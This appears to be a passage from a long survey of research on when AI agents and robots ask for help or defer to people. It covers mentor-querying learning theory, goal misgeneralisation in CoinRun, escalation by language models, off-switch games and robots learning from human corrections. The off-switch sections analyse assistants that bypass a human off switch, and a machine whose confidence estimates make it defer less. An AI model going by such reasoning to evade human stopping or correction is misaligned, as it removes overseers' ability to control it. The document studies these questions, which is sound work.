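Engineers usually have in mind kinds of change that the poem doesn't involve. The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes sensory shifts, which change what a machine perceives, from semantic shifts, which change how the world responds to it. For a driverless car, nightfall is a sensory shift and a loss of tyre grip is a semantic one.

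Detecting such shifts is starting to require less computation. *DEEDEE*, by Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), uses only two statistics, an average over an episode and a measure of its similarity to the training data, and matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation. It is harder to know what to do after an alarm. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) points out that a signal that something has changed does not specify which part of an action to change, or in which direction. This is a reason to hand control to a person, who may know what to change.

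### Asking a mentor before an irreparable mistake

Most learning algorithms try everything and see what works, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. Each action a has a probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's chance of never causing a catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers.

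Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

The agent has to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

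for some constant L. Using advice from x′ in situation x therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. They divide the range of situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so the agent can't use advice about one section to infer the right action in another. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of these. A wrong guess adds an average risk of only one in 40,000 per round, but over a million rounds, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about one in 77,000.

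The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are cheap. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and occasionally asks the mentor at random to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor is known to have chosen the proposed action. The updates limit the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the cost of each. With two possible actions and situations described by n numbers,

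- regret is at most of the order of (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T;
- the number of questions is at most of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ).

Here D is the greatest distance between two situations, and a smaller σ allows situations to be more concentrated in one region.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to worlds where actions have lasting effects and the agent must also earn reward. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why the agent needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no agent can guarantee a good result by itself. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the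 agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and may have gone to Heaven.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking approaches zero. Over T rounds, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers the agent uses to describe a situation. If we ignore constants, an agent that uses one number asks in about 3% of a million rounds. An agent that uses ten asks in 53%, and its rate would not fall to 1% until round 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on constant asking when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could help.

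These theorems do not need a prior over preferences. Because the agent never observes rewards, the guarantees cover every reward function that meets the conditions. Instead of assuming that the prior contains the truth, the theorems assume that the class of policies contains the mentor's and that the agent can measure distance in a way that reflects what matters.

The second assumption fails for the robot that threw away the poem. If its description of the table leaves out whether the paper is valuable, a poem and a shopping list can be at distance zero. Throwing away the poem is a disaster and throwing away the list is harmless, so no value of L satisfies the condition. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The agent also only matches the mentor, so it inherits the mentor's mistakes.

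### Agents that plan for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent with one prior over models of the world and another over models of its mentor. The agent adds world-models to a set, those with the highest posterior probability first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β is 95%, the agent plans for the worst of the first three and ignores the fourth.

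Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model from its posteriors and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. If Y is its own best worst-case value and Z is a random positive number, it defers when

X > Y + Z, or Y = 0.

The agent therefore defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better than the agent's cautious plan, or when every plan might end with no reward.

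Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove a safety result about any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c compares this with the prior probability of a doomed version of the same world, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. As long as E has not happened, the two versions predict the same observations, so no evidence can separate them. If β is high enough, the doomed version stays among the models the agent takes seriously, and the agent avoids E.

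This protects people from harms that the designers never thought to mention, even if the reward signal leaves them out. But the truth must be in the model class, since the bound is meaningless if w = 0. The guarantee can also require extreme caution: if w and c are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a while first could make w much larger in practice. A large enough model class makes it nearly harmless to assume that the truth is included, but the calculations are then intractable.

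The theorem applies only to events that a program can recognise from the agent's own observations and actions. A robot might have thrown away hundreds of sheets of paper but never the only copy of a poem. The theorem would not cover the first time it did so, because the robot's records show that it is throwing away a sheet of paper but not that the sheet is the only copy.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), how often an agent asks for help depends on how much its plausible models of a demonstrator disagree. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the models agree, no probability remains and it never asks. Suppose instead that one model gives the demonstrator a 90% chance of accepting a proposal and another gives 60%. The lowest probabilities are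 60% for accepting and 10% for refusing, so the agent asks 30% of the time.

In a toy example, the agent learns to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. Its 531,441 models include the right one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

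The result depends on including the right model. Each model assumes that a client wants a given feature, such as a Michelin star, on one third of nights, two thirds of nights or every night. Suppose a client wants a star on 60% of nights. After about 230 of the demonstrator's choices, the two-thirds hypothesis is typically 10¹⁴ times as probable as the one-third hypothesis, so the agent drops the latter from its plausible set. It then stops asking about stars, although every hypothesis it started with was wrong. The error here is small, but the plausible hypotheses would stop disagreeing in the same way if the closest one were a poor fit.

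### A coin in the wrong place

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies it in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training, and the agent learned to run right. It often jumped over the coin in tests where the coin could be anywhere. Whenever the agent asked for help, an expert agent trained on the test levels chose the move.

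The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels. Five methods measured how unsure the agent was about its next move, for example by checking whether its most probable move had a low probability. Two others used Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns what normal data look like and gives unusual data a high score. One took the raw image as input and the other took the agent's internal representation of it.

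All seven methods did better than never asking for help. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the five methods based on uncertainty and roughly equalled those based on Deep SVDD. The agent rarely asked when it came to the coin. It usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin and the level had not ended. Random requests came throughout the level, so the expert could often help before the agent missed the coin.

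A further sign of the problem is that moving the coin hardly changed how often the agent was unsure. When Trinh and colleagues set the threshold so that the agent would have asked for help in 20% of training steps, it asked in about 20% of test steps too.

To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. This could not be done in practice, but both controllers did far better than every other method. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably does not include the coin. The agent did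 not need that information in training, since running right was enough. If the representation does omit the coin, a detector that relies on it cannot detect that the coin has moved.

### When to yield control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these results hold more widely. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. At each step, a novice either acts or hands control to a simulated expert, and can take control back later. Each step of expert control carries a penalty of a fixed fraction of the expert's average reward per step. The researchers averaged performance over a range of fractions, since users differ in how much they mind helping.

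They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. The researchers suggest that simple measures are often enough when a change affects the agent's behaviour more than the appearance of its surroundings.

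The novice had to choose its threshold for asking without seeing the test tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulated the test conditions by treating the trained novice as the expert and a less trained copy as the novice. In most environments this worked almost as well as using the real test conditions, although the designers had to know roughly how badly the novice would perform on the test tasks. The methods for deciding when to ask were weaker, and a policy trained with access to the test tasks and the expert did substantially better than they did in ten environments. Such policies usually worked better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or its confidence, as in CoinRun.

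YRC-Bench mainly tests novices that lack skill. The reward function is the same in training and testing, while the mazes get larger, the games get harder or the blocks change colour. A novice pursuing the wrong goal may not hesitate the way an unskilled one might, so a method that does well on the benchmark could still fail when a machine is wrong about what a person wants.

### Language models that escalate decisions

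DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked when language models pass a decision to a person. If a person's time costs c₁ and a mistake costs c₂, a model that knows its probability p of being right should act when

p ≥ 1 − c₁/c₂.

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the model should act when it is at least 75% likely to be right. A model that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points will act when it is as little as 65% likely to be right.

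Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or which of two films a viewer rated higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the model also received a hint about how accurate a prediction based on one feature of the case would be.

The models differed greatly in when they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the hinted accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its estimated threshold was above 100%. Neither size nor architecture predicted these differences. Without hints, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating 80% accuracy against an actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions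 and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time, and GPT-5-mini 64.7%. When the models were told that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating and were allowed to reason for longer, these scores rose to 78.8% and 87.1%. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on the film data, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84% because the model made up accuracy figures. It had learned to use a reliable estimate of its accuracy but not to produce one. All eight models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which may judge their own accuracy better.

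The same difficulty arises when a small model hands over to a larger one in the middle of an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as a problem of when to stop, and finds that the cost depends on how well the small model's estimate of success is calibrated. The paper warns that a model can be confidently wrong, as is the machine that believes an action is worth +4 or +10 when it is worth −20. That machine puts its chance of being right at 100%, so under the cost rule it never escalates, however bad a mistake would be.

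### What deferring achieves

Even a well-timed alarm helps only if the person can make a better decision than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases in which each side knows something the other does not. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

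| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of zero. If the assistant always defers, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only with modern code. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

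If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, always deferring would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2. An alarm is therefore more useful if it comes with the information the person needs. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can reduce deference. In a second example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

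| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always defers, for an average payoff of 1. If they can see the whole number, always deferring averages 7/6, but running type A without asking and deferring only with type B averages 4/3. The person can then infer from a request that the code is type B and, knowing the full version number, stop it in the one case where it does serious damage.

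Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant defers less when it has less information, or when the person can send fewer messages. In another game, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. These results prove that such games exist, but nobody knows how common they are in practice. The analysis also assumes a single round, a rational person and free feedback.

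In these games, deferring less raises the payoff because the assistant's payoff table is correct. Suppose that in the first game, running legacy code on version 2.0 corrupts the files, so its true payoff is −9 instead of −1. An assistant that uses the original table will run legacy code without asking, and the average payoff becomes (3 − 9 + 5)/4 = −0.25. If it always deferred, a person who knew the true payoffs would stop the code every time and get zero.

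### Who pays for false alarms

Most of this work ignores or simplifies the burden of asking for help. Plaut and colleagues count questions but assign them no penalty, Garber and colleagues assign no penalty to feedback either, and YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to every step of help. In practice, false alarms take up the person's time, and they can take up a lot of it because serious mistakes about preferences may be rare.

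Suppose a household robot makes 200 decisions a day, and one decision a month is seriously wrong. Its detector catches 90% of the serious mistakes but also goes off in 5% of familiar situations, the rate that *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* uses to set its threshold. The person gets about 300 false alarms a month, or 333 for every mistake caught. If each takes 30 seconds to deal with, the person spends nearly three hours for each mistake caught. That is worth the time to save a poem, but not to avoid the wrong brand of coffee. If the person gets tired of the alarms and reads only one in ten, the detector will prevent about one serious mistake a year instead of eleven.

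The person who answers the alarms may also not be the one a mistake would harm. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's cost rule assumes that the same person pays for both the review and the mistake. With loans, the lender pays for a reviewer's time, but a wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the harm. If a wrong rejection costs the lender twice as much as a review, the lender will want the machine to act whenever it is at least 50% sure. If the rejection also costs the applicant 20 times as much as a review, counting the applicant's loss would raise the threshold to at least 95%.

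## Experiments with people correcting robots

Most of the detectors described so far have been tested only with simulated people. Since 2018, roboticists at Berkeley and later at MIT have tested one with real people, who correct a robot arm by taking hold of it and moving it. The robot could often detect that a person was correcting something outside its model. It then largely ignored the correction and learned fewer wrong lessons. The experiments did not test a robot that stops and asks what the correction means. In later studies, people taught the robot the missing feature or a language model suggested it.

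### Confidence as part of the belief

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person pushing a robot arm away from her body while it carries a cup. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also lowers the arm, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier paper's remedy from pushes to full demonstrations.

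The robot gives each path x a cost θᵀΦ(x), where Φ(x) lists the path's features, such as its distance from the table, and θ lists how much the person minds each one. With costs in place of values, the usual noisily rational model becomes

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · θᵀΦ(x)).

Designers usually fix β, the person's reliability. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it jointly with θ:

b′(θ, β) = b(θ, β) · P(x | θ, β) / Σ b(θ′, β′) · P(x | θ′, β′).

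If some θ makes the demonstrated path one of the best available, the demonstration is most probable when β is high. If the path is no better than average under any θ, the demonstration is most probable when β is zero, as if the person had chosen at random. The robot's estimate of β is its situational confidence, and it treats a low estimate under every θ as a sign that its hypothesis space lacks what the person cares about.

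Suppose there are three possible paths and two hypotheses, "keep low" and "avoid the laptop". The first path has a penalty of 0 under "keep low" and 1 under "avoid the laptop", the second has penalties of 1 and 0, and the third has a penalty of 2 under both. The robot considers β = 0.1 and β = 10, and starts with equal probabilities for all four combinations. If the person demonstrates the first path, the probability of "keep low" with β = 10 rises from 25% to 59%. If they demonstrate the third, the two hypotheses stay equally probable, but the odds in favour of β = 0.1 become about 150 million to 1. A robot with β fixed at 10 would also have stayed undecided, but it could not have told from its belief that both hypotheses were wrong. The low value of β works like a catch-all hypothesis with its own likelihood.

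This only works if θ has a fixed length, so Bobu and colleagues consider only vectors θ of length 1. Otherwise, a low β could just mean that the weights were large, because multiplying every weight by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged.

### Demonstrations by twelve people

For the 2020 paper, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm, which held a coffee cup, from a cupboard shelf across a laptop to just above a table. The robot modelled three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 computed paths.

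When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right hypothesis. After one good demonstration, the most probable β was 100. After all 12, it was about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop and the robot used a single β for everyone. The robot still identified the right θ.

The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. The robot's confidence was low under every hypothesis, and combining all 12 demonstrations made low values of β even more probable.

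The method failed when the person started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also kept well away from the laptop, and from one of these demonstrations the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest route around their bodies, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence stayed fairly low, although avoiding the laptop remained slightly more likely than the other explanations.

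So the variety of the demonstrations partly corrected the mistake. A household robot may not get that variety. If its owner always sits in the same chair with the laptop beside them, every demonstration may support the wrong hypothesis.

The opposite error, a false alarm, occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot did model this feature, but as the total distance from the table along the path, so the ideal demonstration dropped straight down and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore fit all of the robot's hypotheses poorly, although all 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing preference from a wrong model of how people act. A designer who responded to this false alarm by adding features would leave the wrong model of how people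 act in place.

### Judging a single push

The joint update is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues derive a shortcut. They assume that the person first decides which features the new path should have and then pushes just hard enough to get them. Let u be the actual push and u* the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot models. The robot's model is then

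P(u | β) ∝ β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of components in a push and λ measures how much the person minds effort. The value of β that makes the push most probable is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Confidence therefore falls as the push becomes less efficient. Suppose the robot models only height above the table, and a person pushes the arm with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. This push has a squared length of 25. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, with a squared length of 9. The difference is 16, so with k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂ is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. If the sideways part were only 0.5, β̂ would be 4. The low value in the first case is good reason to suspect that the person wanted something other than a lower cup.

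An efficient push can still mislead the robot. If the person pushes straight down to keep the cup away from a hanging lamp, the push is also an efficient way to lower the arm, so the robot will confidently learn to stay near the table.

The size of β̂ depends on λ, so the robot needs examples to determine which values count as low. Another 12 people each pushed the arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The researchers calculated β̂ with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. It was significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero without it. Pushes meant to correct a feature missing from the model still noticeably changed the features that the robot did model, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not mean to teach it.

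The robot uses these examples to turn β̂ into a probability that its model explains a push, and updates its weights accordingly:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α · w · (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)).

Here α is the size of the learning step and w is roughly the probability that the model explains the push. Earlier methods set w = 1 for every push. If w is zero, the robot learns nothing from that push.

The researchers knew which pushes the model could explain because they had told people what to correct. Designers could calibrate a household robot the same way, by removing features they had thought of, but the results might not carry over to features nobody had thought of.

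### The correction study

Bobu and colleagues then tested the method while the robot was learning. They recruited 12 people who had never used the robot, 10 of them with technical backgrounds. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed everyone the faulty path and the desired one, so that they all taught the same thing. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that learned fully from every push.

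Regret was the difference between the features of the robot's actual path and those of the ideal path. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights also changed less (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Estimating β therefore did no measurable harm when the model was right, though a study of 12 people could miss a small effect.

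Participants noticed less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done. This is expected, because the method only protects what the robot has already learned, and a robot without a feature for the cup's angle still cannot learn to hold the cup upright.

### Stopping to ask or ignoring the correction

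A robot with low situational confidence can stop and ask what the person meant, or it can dismiss the correction and carry on. In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, Bobu (2020) suggests that when misunderstanding the task could be critical, the robot ask, and that it could dismiss the input when it already knows its task and is only accommodating preferences where it can. In the experiments, the robot learned in proportion to its confidence, so it came close to dismissing pushes it could not explain.

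The robot arm defers to a person only when it stops to ask. It gives way while someone pushes it, but if the robot learns nothing from the push, the arm then returns to its planned path. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from a toddler, and the robot has no feature for toddlers. The robot cannot explain the push, so it dismisses the correction and swings the arm back. Milli and colleagues' robot instead becomes more obedient when it receives orders it cannot explain.

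The off-switch game shows how easily a low β can reduce deference. The machine that believes an action is worth +4 or +10 values acting at 7 and deferring at 6.3. It interprets every stop as a mistake, so if it also infers β, repeated stops push its estimate towards zero. It then treats the person's answers as random, which lowers the value of deferring to 3.5. The machine is now less willing to defer, even though it has strong evidence that its model is wrong. Designers would have to add a separate rule that low confidence means stopping. For example, Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot doing collaborative work raise a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ.

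The robot has to detect misspecification before it can respond to it, and Bobu and colleagues consider detection the biggest limitation of their method. In a rich hypothesis space, some wrong hypothesis will often explain the person's input fairly well, so misspecification looks like slight noise. Suppose each wrong hypothesis has an independent 1% chance of fitting a demonstration by accident. The chance that at least one fits is then 17% with 19 wrong hypotheses and almost 100% with 1,000.

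More data can help. If accidental fits are independent, the chance that any one of the 1,000 hypotheses fits three demonstrations in a row is only 0.1%. But they are not independent if the owner always sits in the same chair. Bobu and colleagues therefore call for varied data as well as more of it, and how much is enough is still an open question. Accidental fits make it harder to combine a wider prior with detection, because adding features makes misspecification less likely but makes any that remains harder to notice.

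### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a more useful way to respond when it detects a problem. The robot asks the person for feature traces, which are short movements from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance.

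1. The robot estimates β from a push. If β is high enough, it updates its weights as usual.
2. If β is too low, the robot asks the person for a set of traces. Ten were enough for most of the features tested.
3. It trains a small neural network φ to give each state a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
4. It adds φ to its features with a weight of zero, returns to the push that it could not explain, and uses it to update the weights.

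The last step gives the robot an open hypothesis space. It works only because the robot has kept a record of the original push, as Wenmackers and Romeijn's food inspector had to keep her raw test results.

A few traces contain a lot of information, because every pair of states on a trace shows which one should have the higher value. The network learns from these pairs by assuming that

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

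which allows for an unsteady hand. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give 7,410. The method also assumes that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value, which adds 90 more.

An expert taught the robot six features. With ten traces for each feature, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones across 10,000 test positions, many of them far from the traces. The exception was a rule against passing between two objects. The researchers also compared the method with one that learned a reward directly from full demonstrations. The robot learned more accurate rewards from traces, whatever the amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more recorded states.

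Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, practised on one feature and then gave ten traces for each of three others. The features they taught were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features were more accurate than the rewards the demonstration method learned from an expert on the physical robot. However, an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights on the new features.

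The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can work out which feature a robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues note that a person might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases where people teach each feature in turn before demonstrating the whole task, so they must know all the features in advance.

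The robot's inputs also limit what it can learn. In these experiments, the network received either the positions of the joints and objects or the orientation of the gripper, because training on both together made it learn accidental correlations. Neither input showed whether a cup was full, so the robot could not learn a rule about full cups.

### Moving the object instead of the robot

Traces can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to a laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's path fixed and letting the person move objects in a virtual scene until the path is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the cup cannot be the reason for the change.

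They tested this with traces they generated themselves. With a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could learn from the robot's movements that only the laptop mattered. When they moved the laptop instead of the robot, a model that described each object's position relative to the gripper learned nearly the right feature. The original feature-trace method did not, because its input contained too little information about the scene.

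They also taught the robot to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The original method learned the same rule for open and closed cups. A model that included whether the cup was open learned to distinguish them, but the designers had entered that attribute by hand. Someone still has to list the possible properties before moving objects around can show which one matters.

### Asking about a named feature

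A robot can also make its question more specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers demonstrations in which people neglect something they care about because they are concentrating on something else. When people attend to a feature, its value varies little between demonstrations. A feature that varies widely could be one they neglected or one they don't care about, so the robot names it and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. The robot also gives each feature its own β, so that carelessness about the laptop does not make the robot discount how the person held the cup.

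Twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, showed people what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, the reward worsened by 0.018 and 0.016. The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were small but statistically significant.

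This is direct evidence that a well-aimed question gets better information from people than a vague one. But the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, and they told the participants about all four goals in advance. The robot also chooses from a given list, so it can't ask about a feature missing from its hypothesis space.

### Letting a language model propose the feature

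Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to extend the robot's list of features. They give it a person's demonstration and the path the robot currently ranks highest, and ask which feature best explains the difference. The language model names a feature and writes code to measure it. The robot then estimates the feature's weight from the demonstrations and plans a new path. If the new path still differs too much from the demonstration, the process repeats.

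They scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. On small grid maps, where the missing feature was a stove, lava or water, the method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on new layouts. With a simulated arm that had to avoid a laptop, it scored 0.90 when the goal changed and 0.93 when the laptop moved. When the arm had to keep away from a person, the method scored only 0.66 with new goals, about the same as a language model that wrote the whole reward function itself (0.67). The advantage of learning from demonstrations therefore varied with the feature.

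Peng and colleagues used the true features to decide when the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration. A robot in a home does not have access to these features, so a person would have to judge whether it had learned enough. Situational confidence might also help, but it would fail to flag a proposed feature that happened to fit the demonstrations for the wrong reason.

People can also explain a correction in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person types something like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the robot's current features capture the complaint, which the earlier work used β to do. If not, it adds a feature for distance from the laptop. It then broadens that feature to cover other electronic devices and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden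 bowl. The person's words thus expand the hypothesis space, as they do with assistants that extract goals from dialogue.

The system, FLEX, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven tests on grid maps. Peng and colleagues' method can only add features, so it did worse when the robot needed to broaden or remove one, and it scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm in five successive situations. They rated FLEX significantly higher than Peng and colleagues' method for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and for avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047).

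The researchers chose the preferences in advance, and all of them were easy for a language model to guess: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from tissues and a bowling ball away from glass. They acknowledge that FLEX's reliance on common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the wooden bowl is an heirloom, the language model may still remove the bowl from the robot's features after a complaint about the laptop. The owner can ask for the feature back, but may not notice it is missing until the robot spills coffee on the bowl.

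## Trials of language-model assistants that add goals as they talk

A robot that learns from pushes needs a feature for everything a person might care about, but a language model can describe a new goal in an ordinary sentence. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use this ability to give assistance games an open hypothesis space. Their assistant keeps a short list of possible goals and adds to it during the conversation. In their trials, it mostly did at least as well as assistants without one. But it can consider only goals its language model generates or the person mentions, and other studies show that current assistants often fail to ask about things they have not been told.

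### A set of goals that can change

In the original game, the person has one fixed θ, and the designers must specify its possible values in advance. This is true even of Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, which has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Ma and colleagues make one change to the original game, replacing θ with a set of goals whose number and content can vary over time. They call the result an open-universe assistance game, a name taken from earlier planning models in which the number of objects is unknown, as when the planner has not seen a shop's stock.

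In one example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients" and settles on a vanilla cake for 12. When the assistant asks a question, the shopper adds "no dairy", and later names particular brands. Once the cart satisfies a goal, that goal is removed from the set of current goals. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

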